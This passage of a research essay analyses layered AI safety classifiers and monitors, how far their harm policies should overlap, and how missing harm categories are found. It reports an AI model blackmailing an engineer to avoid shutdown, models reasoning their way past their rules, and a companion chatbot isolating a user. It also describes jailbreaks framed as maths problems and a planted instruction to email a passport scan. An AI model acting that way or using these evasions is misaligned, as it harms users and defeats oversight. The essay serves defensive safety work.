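The reviewer's own policy matters even more. Of the 220 harmful requests under review, 27 break only the second policy. A reviewer who applied the original policy would clear all 27, correctly under that policy. The stack would then miss 62 harmful requests, slightly more than it would without a second policy. The reviewer therefore needs both policies, or instructions to judge whether someone could get hurt.

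OpenAI reviews subjects such as biology and self-harm differently. Small, fast classifiers first decide whether content falls within the subject, and Safety Reasoner then examines what they flag. This saves a lot of computing. A second policy in that position can correct false alarms and sort cases more finely, but it can't catch content the classifiers miss, because that content never reaches it.

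A company could also review only the verdicts that a guard is unsure about, if the guard's confidence scores are reliable. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had confidence scores off by more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. In their own guard, extra training on the same cases in several formats reduced the error to 6 to 10 points. With that training, the guard was confident enough to decide about three-quarters of the cases alone, compared with 34% to 42% without the part that corrects its confidence.

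Review takes time and can come too late to prevent some harms. Daniel's chatbot isolated him over three weeks, so a reviewer who read the transcript a day late could still have helped. But once someone has read instructions for a weapon, the damage is done, so the company would have to hold back the answer until it had been reviewed.

### The case for one shared policy

Users get consistent answers when every layer follows the same policy. Suppose the nurse's policy forbids telling anonymous users what dose of a drug is lethal, while the lawyer's permits it with a disclaimer. If a pharmacist asks, the chatbot starts to answer under the lawyer's policy, and then a classifier following the nurse's policy cuts it off. A differently worded question may get through, so the pharmacist can't tell what is allowed.

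Appeals are also hard to settle, because when either policy can refuse a request, the stack enforces a combination that neither author wrote or intended. Bishop's objection to specifications that don't mean the same thing, made about programs that vote on a result, applies here too. *SingGuard* acknowledges the same difficulty inside a single guard, where conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent judgements across products and regions.

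Outsiders can check one published standard more easily than several. Anthropic's specification for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers lets a refused user or an auditor compare the decision with the text. With four policies, an auditor needs four texts, four sets of test cases and a record of which text each layer followed when the decision was made.

A team that maintains four policies has a quarter as much time to improve each one as it would have for a single policy. Even people who had the rules in front of them matched only 88% to 90% of the labels in Song and colleagues' benchmark, so a policy usually needs clearer wording and more examples long after its first draft.

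A company can use two authors without giving the layers separate policies. In the example, each author leaves out 5% of harmful cases, including 2% that both leave out. If the company merges the drafts and gives the combined policy to both layers, it leaves out only that 2%, and the layers jointly miss 2.98% of harmful requests, compared with 3.52% when they keep separate policies. Most of the benefit comes from having a second author, and merging keeps it because each layer covers every case that either author included.

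The merged policy has to stay easy to apply, though. If its length and exceptions raised each layer's miss rate on covered cases from 10% to more than about 12.5%, the separate policies would do better. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a loss is possible, especially if the merged text keeps the lawyer's exceptions alongside the nurse's prohibitions. Merging also keeps the extra false alarms, since both layers now flag whatever either author wanted flagged. And because the layers share one text, a bad edit affects all of them. A careless exemption for fiction, for example, would lead every layer to let through harmful content that users present as a story.

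A company can get much of both by giving every layer the same permissions but varying some of the prohibitions. Every layer that can block follows the published policy and its exceptions, so a verified security tester gets the same treatment throughout. A layer that can't block follows a policy written by someone else, and its flags go to a person who can decide that a new rule is needed. In Daniel's case, the company would keep its twelve categories for the chatbot and the message classifier, and give the nurse's policy to the nightly monitor. No unpublished rule would block a user's message, and the monitor could use three weeks of conversations to detect that Daniel had stopped seeing anyone.

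## Can a layer be specified without a list of harms?

The nurse's policy for Daniel's monitor would still list only the harms she thought of. A company can instead specify a layer by describing ordinary use and flagging departures from it, by listing the tasks its system may perform and refusing the rest, or by stating a broad principle and letting the layer judge each case. None of these requires anyone to foresee a particular harm. But each has blind spots, and the layer adds protection only where it catches harms that the list misses.

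### Flagging whatever looks unusual

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector from harmless examples alone. They argue that a guard trained on known attacks will always lag behind attackers, who need only find a request unlike the harmful examples it learned from.

Their corpus is about 40,000 harmless prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions to AI assistants such as Alpaca and Dolly. Three embedding models each convert a prompt into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, with similar texts close together. To judge a new prompt, the detector takes four measurements on each map:

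- Precision: draw a ball around every harmless prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest harmless neighbours. Does the new prompt fall inside any of these balls?
- Density: how many of the balls contain it?
- Recall: draw a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the same test. What share of the harmless corpus falls inside?
- Coverage: does any harmless prompt fall inside?

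Ganguly and colleagues then fit a statistical model to the twelve numbers that harmless prompts produce. The detector flags a prompt if its numbers would be improbable for a harmless one. A request for help declining an invitation should produce numbers close to those of many harmless prompts, while a paragraph of scrambled characters should produce numbers far from all of them.

The most striking result is on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts. Ganguly and colleagues report that, at a threshold that catches 95% of the posts, their detector wrongly flags 2.0% of harmless prompts, against 75.2% for what they call the best existing guard. Two other guards in their results do better than that, though still far worse than the detector. Google's Perspective API flags 51.7%, and the multilingual guard PolyGuard flags 53.2%.

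These percentages may instead be miss rates at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, which is how anomaly-detection researchers often define this measure. The 22.2% on OR-Bench, a test of borderline prompts, matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, and the 4.35% on a set of 46 disguised attacks matches 2 of the 46. Neither figure matches a whole number of harmless prompts. If they are miss rates, the detector missed 2.0% of the offensive posts and flagged 5% of harmless prompts, five times the rate assumed for each layer in the earlier million-request example.

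### Harm, or just a different dataset?

The harmful items in these tests came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones came from the researchers' corpus of instructions. A detector that distinguished social-media posts from instructions would do well on OffensEval even if it could not identify offensive posts. The obvious control would be inoffensive posts from the same site.

Other researchers have shown how easily a detector can learn the wrong difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A separate classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. On a dataset the probes had not trained on, their AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by 0.080 to 0.165, depending on the language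 model. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that the accuracy of probes fell by 60 to 90 points when harmful prompts kept their form but not their content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Unlike Ganguly and colleagues' detector, those probes had learned from harmful examples, but their harmless examples came from Alpaca or Dolly, two of the sources Ganguly and colleagues used.

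Ganguly and colleagues also report AUROCs of at least 0.96 on policy violations in five subjects from POLY-GUARD, including code and human resources. They took their harmless items from the general corpus, although the benchmark's own harmless examples would have been an ideal control. The detector might therefore score an ordinary question about sick leave as just as unusual as a plan to discriminate.

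When the harmless and harmful examples come from the same source, the detector's advantage mostly disappears. On OR-Bench, where the researchers fitted the detector to the benchmark's own harmless prompts, its best AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard, a small conventional guard. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies from the HH-RLHF dataset, every method performed at about chance. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the two replies often differ by only a few words and that the "safe" ones contain a lot of profanity. The dataset is therefore a poor test of harm detection, but the result confirms that the method needs a visible difference between safe and harmful text.

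Another problem is that recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test. Hundreds of harmful prompts from one dataset lie close together, so the ball around each is small and contains few harmless prompts. A lone harmful request in ordinary traffic has no such close neighbours. With only precision and density, which compare each prompt with the harmless corpus, the reported error on four benchmarks rose from about 1% to between 21% and 35%. The higher range is probably closer to what a company would see in use.

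### Harmful requests in ordinary words

A poisoner and a worried parent can use the same words to ask how many tablets of a medicine are dangerous. A list of harms can be used to block the subject for everyone, but a description of normal use can't, because worried parents' questions are part of normal use.

The detector's results fit this argument fairly well. It did worse than conventional guards on several collections of direct harmful requests. Its best AUROC was 0.81 on HarmBench, against 0.89 for Llama Guard 3, and 0.73 on BeaverTails, against 0.85 for DuoGuard. But it reached 0.97 on AdvBench, so it doesn't always do poorly on direct requests. It also caught 44 of the 46 disguised attacks, which presented harmful requests as study questions. However, one method produced all 46, and they may share a style that sets them apart from the harmless prompts.

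Daniel's request for a polite note to his sister is very typical. If the company fitted a detector to its own past conversations, and the chatbot had already isolated many users, those users' conversations would help define what is normal. Someone has to remove harmful examples from the corpus first, which requires some idea of harm. The appendix to *Trust the Typical* lists HH-RLHF as a source of a quarter of the "safe" corpus, although the paper's discussion says the same dataset contains toxic text.

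The detector still misses different cases than a harm list does. It can flag a new way of encoding a request that no list mentions, but it can also miss a plainly worded request for something every list forbids. It is therefore a weak replacement for a list but may be a useful addition. In the earlier example of a 5% gap, three layers on one policy miss 5.10% of harmful cases. Replacing the third layer with a detector that misses 58.5% of harmful cases, its reported error on HarmBench, would lower the stack's miss rate to 3.5% if the detector's misses were independent of the other two layers'. The real benefit would be smaller if, as in Daniel's case, the harms that lists omit tend to look ordinary.

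In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a model's internal activity instead of the wording. They group harmless inputs into clusters and flag an input whose active features lie far from its nearest cluster. Across six models, their two detectors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. A probe with labels is therefore better at finding harms like those in its labels, but the comparison doesn't show which would do better on a harm that nobody had labelled.

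### Listing what the system may do

A bank can define its assistant by a list of allowed tasks: show balances, list recent payments, move money between a customer's own accounts and block a lost card. The assistant refuses everything else. Nobody has to think of investment advice or false election dates in advance, and the question about buying SPY that got past general guards is not on the list.

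An omission from a harm list lets harmful requests through, perhaps unnoticed, whereas an omission from a task list stops customers from doing what they came to do, and they complain.

A narrow scope also makes enforcement easier. When Ganguly and colleagues defined normal use as maths problems, nearly every method they tried, including older ones that had failed on hate speech, could separate these from questions about philosophy, literature or cooking. Differences between datasets undermined the other tests, but they are what this layer needs to detect.

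Checking the subject isn't enough, though. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewrote harmful requests as maths problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to a standard set of plainly worded requests, but gave harmful answers to 8% of the maths versions. A maths tutor that checked only the subject would let those requests in.

For AI agents, a company can enforce much of the list in ordinary code. An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, however persuasive the request. If the travel assistant from the earlier example could send documents only to the hotel on the booking, the hidden instruction to email a passport scan to a "verification desk" would fail even if every classifier missed it.

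Companies already write rules of this type. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces the guard that Li and colleagues later tested, sorts 5,000 such rules into groups that harm taxonomies don't cover, including transactions, regulatory compliance and agents' tasks. One rule requires an agent to get the user's consent before adding records to a database. These rules limit particular actions but don't form a complete list of what is allowed.

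A list of permitted tasks misses harm done through those tasks. For example, a fraudster can trick a bank customer into transferring her savings, and the bank permits transfers. Tighter permissions, such as a limit on payments to new recipients, help, but someone has to foresee the abuse to set the limit.

A list of allowed tasks doesn't work for a general assistant, because people ask it for almost anything. An entry broad enough to be useful, such as "help with writing", also covers the notes that cut Daniel off from his friends. His companion chatbot has the same problem, since its job is to talk about whatever he likes. But a company can still restrict the powerful parts of a general system. For example, an agent might discuss any subject but pay only sellers that its user has approved.

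### Stating a principle and asking for judgement

A company can also give a layer one broad instruction, such as to flag anything likely to leave someone worse off. Anthropic tested a version of this in 2023 using constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers under written principles. Developers then train a chatbot to give answers like the ones the model chose.

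Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared two sets of principles. One set targeted five specific traits, including a stated desire for power. The other had nine differently worded versions of one question, which answer was better for humanity. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on several of the nine tests related to those traits. They did badly on the test for a stated desire for self-identity, where the safer answer won only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. The general principles worked well on these traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

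Kundu and colleagues also came close to testing unlisted harms, using 500 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for harmlessness. A scoring model trained on the general principles identified the less harmful answer more often than one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, although its training did not target conventional harms. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

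Anthropic has since relied more on judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", partly so that Claude can act well in situations that rules fail to anticipate. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that it still prohibits some things absolutely, such as helping with bioweapons. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a constitution that favours judgement is more robust to new circumstances, at least in principle.

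Four months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that used fictional scenarios. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. The constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios, but training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

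Examples of correct behaviour helped less on their own than when they came with explanations. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, all ending in the right choice, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

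This is good evidence that principles can cover situations nobody listed. Covering unlisted harms is harder, and blackmail doesn't test this because almost everyone already knows it is wrong. The experiment also measured a model's own conduct, not its ability to judge other people's conversations. Kutasov and colleagues add that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't test.

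Later training can also undo what a model has learned. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking their constitutions, models that had learned the reasons for the rules started breaking them about as easily as models that had learned only the rules. A model that can apply a principle to new cases can also argue that a case falls outside it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon".

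A broad principle can have gaps too, but they come from how the model interprets it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model fills in a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, in ways that are hard to see before release. The monitors in *Beyond Content Safety* had a similar problem. Without a list of error types, some models caught most reasoning loops, while Gemini 3 Flash caught almost none.

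That difference suggests that using several vendors' models helps more with a broad principle than with a precise list. *Self-CTRL* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that judges may disagree when applying vague rules but should mostly agree when applying precise ones. Models that interpret a principle differently effectively follow different specifications. But models trained on similar writing may also interpret it the same way, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

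Writing out the principles makes a layer's coverage more predictable. The training method in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) teaches a model to reason about whatever principles it is given at the time of use, and this skill carried over to medical and financial principles it had not been trained on. Someone still had to write those principles, so the method makes a new policy easier to apply but does not make it complete.

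The main advantage of a broad principle is that nobody has to think of a harm in advance, because the layer only has to recognise it in a conversation. Few policy writers would list a chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends, but a monitor would have a fair chance of detecting this if it read all three weeks of Daniel's transcripts and assessed whether someone who cared about him would be worried. The same test would be of little use to a classifier that sees one message at a time.

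### Four specifications for one bank assistant

The table shows how a general harm list and the three alternatives would treat requests that a bank's assistant might receive. The detector of unusual requests learns from the bank's past conversations. The entries are judgements, not test results.

| Request | General harm list | Departure from normal use | Task list | Broad principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
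| Instructions for a pipe bomb | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Advice on whether to buy a fund | Missed | Missed if customers often ask | Caught | Probably missed |
| A one-penny payment to an ex-partner with a threat in the reference field | Caught if the layer reads the field | Probably missed | Missed | Caught if the layer reads the field |
| A transfer of a customer's savings to a "safe account" on a stranger's advice | Probably missed | Caught if the detector looks at amounts | Missed | Caught if she mentions the stranger |
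| Harmless: a widow asks how to close her husband's account | Answered | Possibly refused | Refused if nobody listed it | Answered |

The bank gains most by adding a task list to its harm list. The task list stops investment advice, and the harm list can still catch a threat inside a permitted payment. The savings transfer could get past both. To stop it, the bank needs a layer that checks something else, such as the payment's size or what the customer has said about the caller.

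A general assistant can't use a complete task list, so the choice is between a detector of unusual wording and a broad principle. The detector is the better addition if the company mainly fears new jailbreaks. For harms like Daniel's, a broad principle is more promising, provided that the layer applying it sees whole conversations and that the chatbot's training doesn't rest on the same reading of the principle.

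## How are missing harms found before every layer misses them?

In Daniel's case, vendor C's monitor could answer only with one of twelve codes or "safe". A guard could also answer that something is harmful but fits nothing on its list. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard to give that answer.

### A guard that reports a missing category

The researchers began with about 87,000 examples of text, images and combinations of the two, and used several open models to sort the unsafe ones into 28 narrow categories. During training, the guard's prompt listed these categories with some deleted at random. If the right category was still listed, the guard had to choose it. If not, the guard earned part of its reward for reporting that no category fitted and the rest for suggesting a name of about four words. A program scored the name by how close its meaning was to that of the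 deleted category.

Yu and colleagues tested the guard by deleting half of the categories from each list and giving it unsafe items. Across seven test sets, the larger version of ProGuard had F1 scores of 57 to 68 for spotting items whose category had been deleted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15 to 43 and GPT-4o-mini scored 32 to 57, because they tended to wrongly assign items to one of the remaining categories.

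ProGuard clearly beats the general models, but its scores are still low. If half of the items had lost their category, a guard that always answered "nothing fits" would score about 67. ProGuard doesn't do that, since it chose the right category for 30% to 77% of unsafe items when given a complete list. The category names it suggested averaged between 6 and 33 points out of 100, and Gemini's were better on two of the seven sets. Someone would still have to read the cases to work out what was missing.

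Because every test item was already known to be unsafe, the test measures whether a guard detects that a label is missing, not whether it would block a harm nobody had listed. In use, ProGuard first classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe, and it names a harm only if it classifies the conversation as unsafe. The deleted categories were also harms that somebody had thought of. ProGuard's full list includes psychological manipulation, so with that entry deleted it might well report Daniel's chatbot under a similar name. There is less reason to expect this for a harm that appears nowhere in its training data.

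A simpler version of the idea is to add a category called "other". In a field study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports that a model assigned only 1.4% of the issues it identified to that category. The list of categories may have been nearly complete, or the model may have forced issues into the nearest category, as Gemini did. The figure also leaves out anything the model didn't recognise as an issue.

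### Grouping real conversations

Companies can also study how people use a system without deciding in advance what to look for. *Clio* (2024) presents an Anthropic tool that summarises conversations, groups summaries with similar meanings and labels each group. To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the share its classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were the useful ones for checking the classifiers.

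The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic's policy already banned these translations, so the harm was specified but poorly detected. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, while flagging harmless conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

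Clio also grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, which Anthropic forbids. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to search political conversations for harms it hadn't anticipated, and most of what it removed was campaign work its policy already prohibited. Clio found misuse that checks on single conversations can't detect, but the published examples include no clear case of a harm missing from the policy. It also can't find rare misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

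*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion method that does have such a case. A model summarises each interaction, then writes a report on the summaries, usually for one user at a time. Its instructions list potential harms but also tell it to flag anything overtly harmful that is not on the list. When monitoring Claude's computer use, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list had not explicitly covered. Most public taxonomies would have covered them, so the harm was new only to that list. The method would suit Daniel's conversations better than Clio would, since one report could show that he had turned down everyone he knew.

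### What customers and users report

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guard that businesses place around their chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company learns about missing harm categories mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices the guard letting through requests for help with gambling.

Sangfor also searches automatically. A program measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the guard's training examples, then groups the most different ones. When a group has at least 30 conversations, Sangfor's security staff decide whether it shows a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. Ming and colleagues don't say how many categories this search found before a customer did.

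The table shows F1 scores for three categories that Sangfor added in 2026. The public guards are eight models from the Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and YuFeng-XGuard families.

| New category | Eight public guards | Sangfor's guard in March 2026 | After the update for that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 0 to 27 | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 16 to 89 | 61 | 99 |
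| Help with gambling | 7 to 84 | 52 | 99 |

A second public guard would have added little on territorial sovereignty, partly because the traffic mixes Chinese and English and some of these guards work mainly in English. A company in another country might also leave this category out on purpose. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scored 89 and 84 on the other two categories without any update, so Sangfor could have closed much of both gaps before anyone noticed them by adding another vendor's guard.

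Ming and colleagues also tested a guard that updates itself when a detector reports unusual input. It never updated for either kind of misinformation, because false claims in plain prose didn't look unusual. Detectors of unusual wording can miss harmful requests in ordinary words for the same reason.

People who don't complain to a company may still complain in public. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a Gemini model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts alone. Of the 24 categories in an expert list from MIT, the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power.

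It also contained harms that the expert list lacked, such as grief over losing an AI companion, which about 8,500 posts discussed. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again the following February, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The surges were visible within days. Incident databases are slower because they depend on news coverage or submitted reports, but they are large. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database holds more than 17,000 incidents.

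A company's decision to withdraw a model caused this grief, so no guard could have prevented it by reading messages. Rowe and colleagues suggest giving users advance notice and letting them keep their chat histories. Reports can reveal harms like this one that don't belong in a safeguard's policy. Reports also miss people who don't feel harmed, such as Daniel, who thinks the chatbot is helping him. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing.

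Developers can also look for missing harms in published research. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes an agent that searches new papers and reports for threats to AI systems that operate computers, adds them to a taxonomy and uses each new document to improve its search terms. Guards are then trained on tasks built from that taxonomy. The search could stop when the agent finds no new search terms, though the published reports may still omit some harms.

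### Testing without a category list

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and found instructions ranging from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to detailed taxonomies. They then had an AI attacker work from 45 versions of the instructions. The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of model under attack. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time when the instructions defined the harm explicitly and 19% when they didn't, though the definitions came with particular templates, which may explain some of the difference.

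Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for. But their own attacks all targeted named kinds of harm, so their results don't show how many unlisted harms an open exercise would find.

Testers who work from the developer's list of harms look where the developer has already looked. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that defence teams often strengthen a system against known categories beforehand, so attacks based on those categories achieve less. Much testing is still organised this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at 7% for identifying unknown risks, because its red-teaming stays within predetermined categories. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes tests by outside experts on topics in the company's usage policy,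 and lists research on emerging risks separately.

A better starting point is a new ability of the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team starts there because benchmarks measure harms people already know about. When models became more persuasive, the team asked how someone might use that maliciously and built tests for it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives a similar example. Before launching Claude's computer-use tool, the company found that it could help people create and spread spam, and built new detection methods. Neither company has published how many new categories of harm this work finds, so it is hard to compare with customer reports.

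### Working backwards from a loss

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 programming experiment with John Knight, later developed a hazard analysis method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Analysts start with a loss they want to prevent, map which parts of the system control what, and ask how each part's actions could lead to that loss.

For the companion chatbot, an analyst might start with the harm "a user loses touch with the people who support him". The chatbot influences how Daniel answers invitations. The message classifier checks one request at a time, and the monitor reviews all three weeks but has no instruction that mentions relationships. Starting from the harm lets the analyst find this gap without having to think of a forbidden message.

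*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that STPA revealed technical, human and organisational factors missing from an earlier safety argument about the same scenario. STPA can also find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed, as those in Daniel's stack do. But somebody has to name the loss first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also warns that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

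Experts in a field can identify harms that AI developers might not think of. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), researchers combined five patient-safety frameworks, then refined the result with practising clinicians over several rounds until they reached consensus. The final taxonomy for general medical chatbots has 21 risks. Many concern how patients communicate, such as accidentally leaving something out or making something up. The risk that a patient forgets to mention a medicine has no obvious place in a general list of forbidden content.

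Sorting existing lists of harms by what each category describes can also expose a gap. Of the 144 categories that Egal and Taskin examined, 104 describe the model's output and 25 the user's intent. Only 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user, and in 10 of those the AI system is the cause. Child abuse appears repeatedly, but always as something the model must not produce or the user must not intend. Sorting the categories this way makes it easy to see that none covers a child who reports abuse by someone else, and it requires no conversations or test prompts.

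### When only one layer objects

Reviewers can find some of a stack's gaps if its layers follow different policies. When one layer flags a conversation and another doesn't, a reviewer can check whether the second layer made a mistake or its policy omits a harm.

In the earlier example of a million requests, two layers that share a policy disagree about roughly 4,200 requests, mostly harmless ones. These include none of the 50 harmful requests that the policy omits, because neither layer flags those. Layers with different policies disagree about roughly 16,200 requests, so reviewers read almost four times as many cases, but 27 of them are harms that the original policy omitted.

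That is still only one case in 600, and the 27 may concern several harms. Reviewers would do better to group the cases by subject first, as Sangfor does, than to read them in the order they arrive.

Real guards show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on about 308,000 sentences from the web and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard 3 and those two. Llama Guard 3's policy gives more weight to intellectual property and privacy. Of the sentences it flagged that four filters used to clean training data had passed, 69% were flagged for one of those two subjects, which none of the four filters looks for.

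Most of the flags were still poor leads. Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and judged that 91% of those the guards flagged should stay in the training data. Live conversations might give different results. All three guards flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. Comparing the guards wouldn't expose that bias, because they share it.

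Layers that share a policy mostly disagree about how to read it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the same 177 rules, and they usually chose the same label. When they differed, one might call an item rude and the other safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a stricter and a looser version of a guard under one policy, by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and labelling items "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. This is a good way to find borderline cases of listed harms, but both versions learned from labels based on the same list, so it may not reveal harms the list omits.

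A company with only one layer might send a person the cases that layer is least sure about. But *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can be confident about cases on which people disagree, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language.

Reviewers disagree as well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk judged 125 actions proposed by AI agents and agreed with a kappa of only 0.52. If one reviewer dismisses a group of similar flags, a second person should review the group before the company discards it.

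### From a discovery to a working rule

Once people have confirmed a new harm, someone has to describe it, produce labelled examples and get the guard to apply the description. Sangfor has published how long this takes for its small guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

- Staff spend about two hours confirming the harm and preparing a description with at least 30 examples.
- AI models take about five hours to write some 4,000 training conversations. For gambling, half ask for help placing bets and the other half are harmless requests on the same subject, so the guard can't simply learn to block the topic.
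- Another three hours go on checking the examples and choosing the ones the current guard finds difficult.
- Training takes about six hours, plus eight more if the first result isn't good enough.

The process takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. The new version replaces the old one only if its F1 on the new harm is at least 95 and it loses no more than five points on any harm added earlier. After the gambling update, the guard caught 99% of harmful requests on the subject, up from 43%, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way, including new jailbreak techniques, and failed on an attack in a language with little training data.

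That time is counted only from when someone notices the harm, and noticing may take months. The process also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it couldn't yet train the guard to recognise what happened to Daniel over three weeks.

Changing the prompt of a policy-conditioned guard such as YuFeng-XGuard is quicker than retraining, because it mainly takes the time needed to write and test the text. But the guard may not follow the new prompt, as SingGuard often didn't with newly banned content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model, although some may have had no matching content in the test. A company can use a changed prompt as a stopgap while it retrains a guard.

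Changing the chatbot's own training usually takes longest, as with OpenAI's months of work on emotional reliance.

### One definition in every layer

When a company finds a missing harm, the obvious response is to add it to every layer at once. Suppose a reviewer reads Daniel's conversations, and that afternoon the company sends all three vendors a new category, "replies that urge a user to cut off family or friends".

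The wording is both too narrow and too broad. Daniel's chatbot never urged him to do anything. It agreed with him, spoke poorly of his sister and drafted polite refusals, so a literal reader would still mark the conversation safe. But if a woman asks for help ending contact with a violent father, the chatbot could refuse, the classifier could block her message and the monitor could report her. The change replaced an omission shared by all the layers with a shared bad definition, and their agreement makes that definition look correct.

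Sangfor's process has the same weakness. One description guides both the models that write the training examples and those that check them, so a mistake in it would pass through both stages. If the test labels contained the same mistake, the guard could also score 99. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step to ensure that the evidence is sound and to make it harder for attackers to plant false examples.

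A company can test a definition before relying on it by labelling the same conversations under the old and new wording, then reading those whose labels changed. *CoPE* (2025), a small model that labels content according to a written policy, was developed using a similar check. People inspected the items whose labels differed between successive versions of a policy and settled the unclear ones. In the companion chatbot's case, the label on the woman's request would change and the label on Daniel's conversation would not, which would reveal both faults.

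The company could also give the new category to the nightly monitor first, since the monitor can't block anyone. After a week or two of reviewing its flags, the company would rewrite the definition and pass it to the other layers. The harm continues in the meantime, so for a newly discovered way to make a weapon, the company should update every layer immediately and accept some wrongful refusals until it has corrected the definition. For a harm that builds up over weeks, it can usually wait.

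Even then, the monitor doesn't need the same wording as the other layers. A second writer could define the harm from the conversations that led to the new category, without seeing the first definition. If the chatbot then refuses to help a woman leave her violent father and the monitor doesn't flag her request, the disagreement will send her case to a reviewer.
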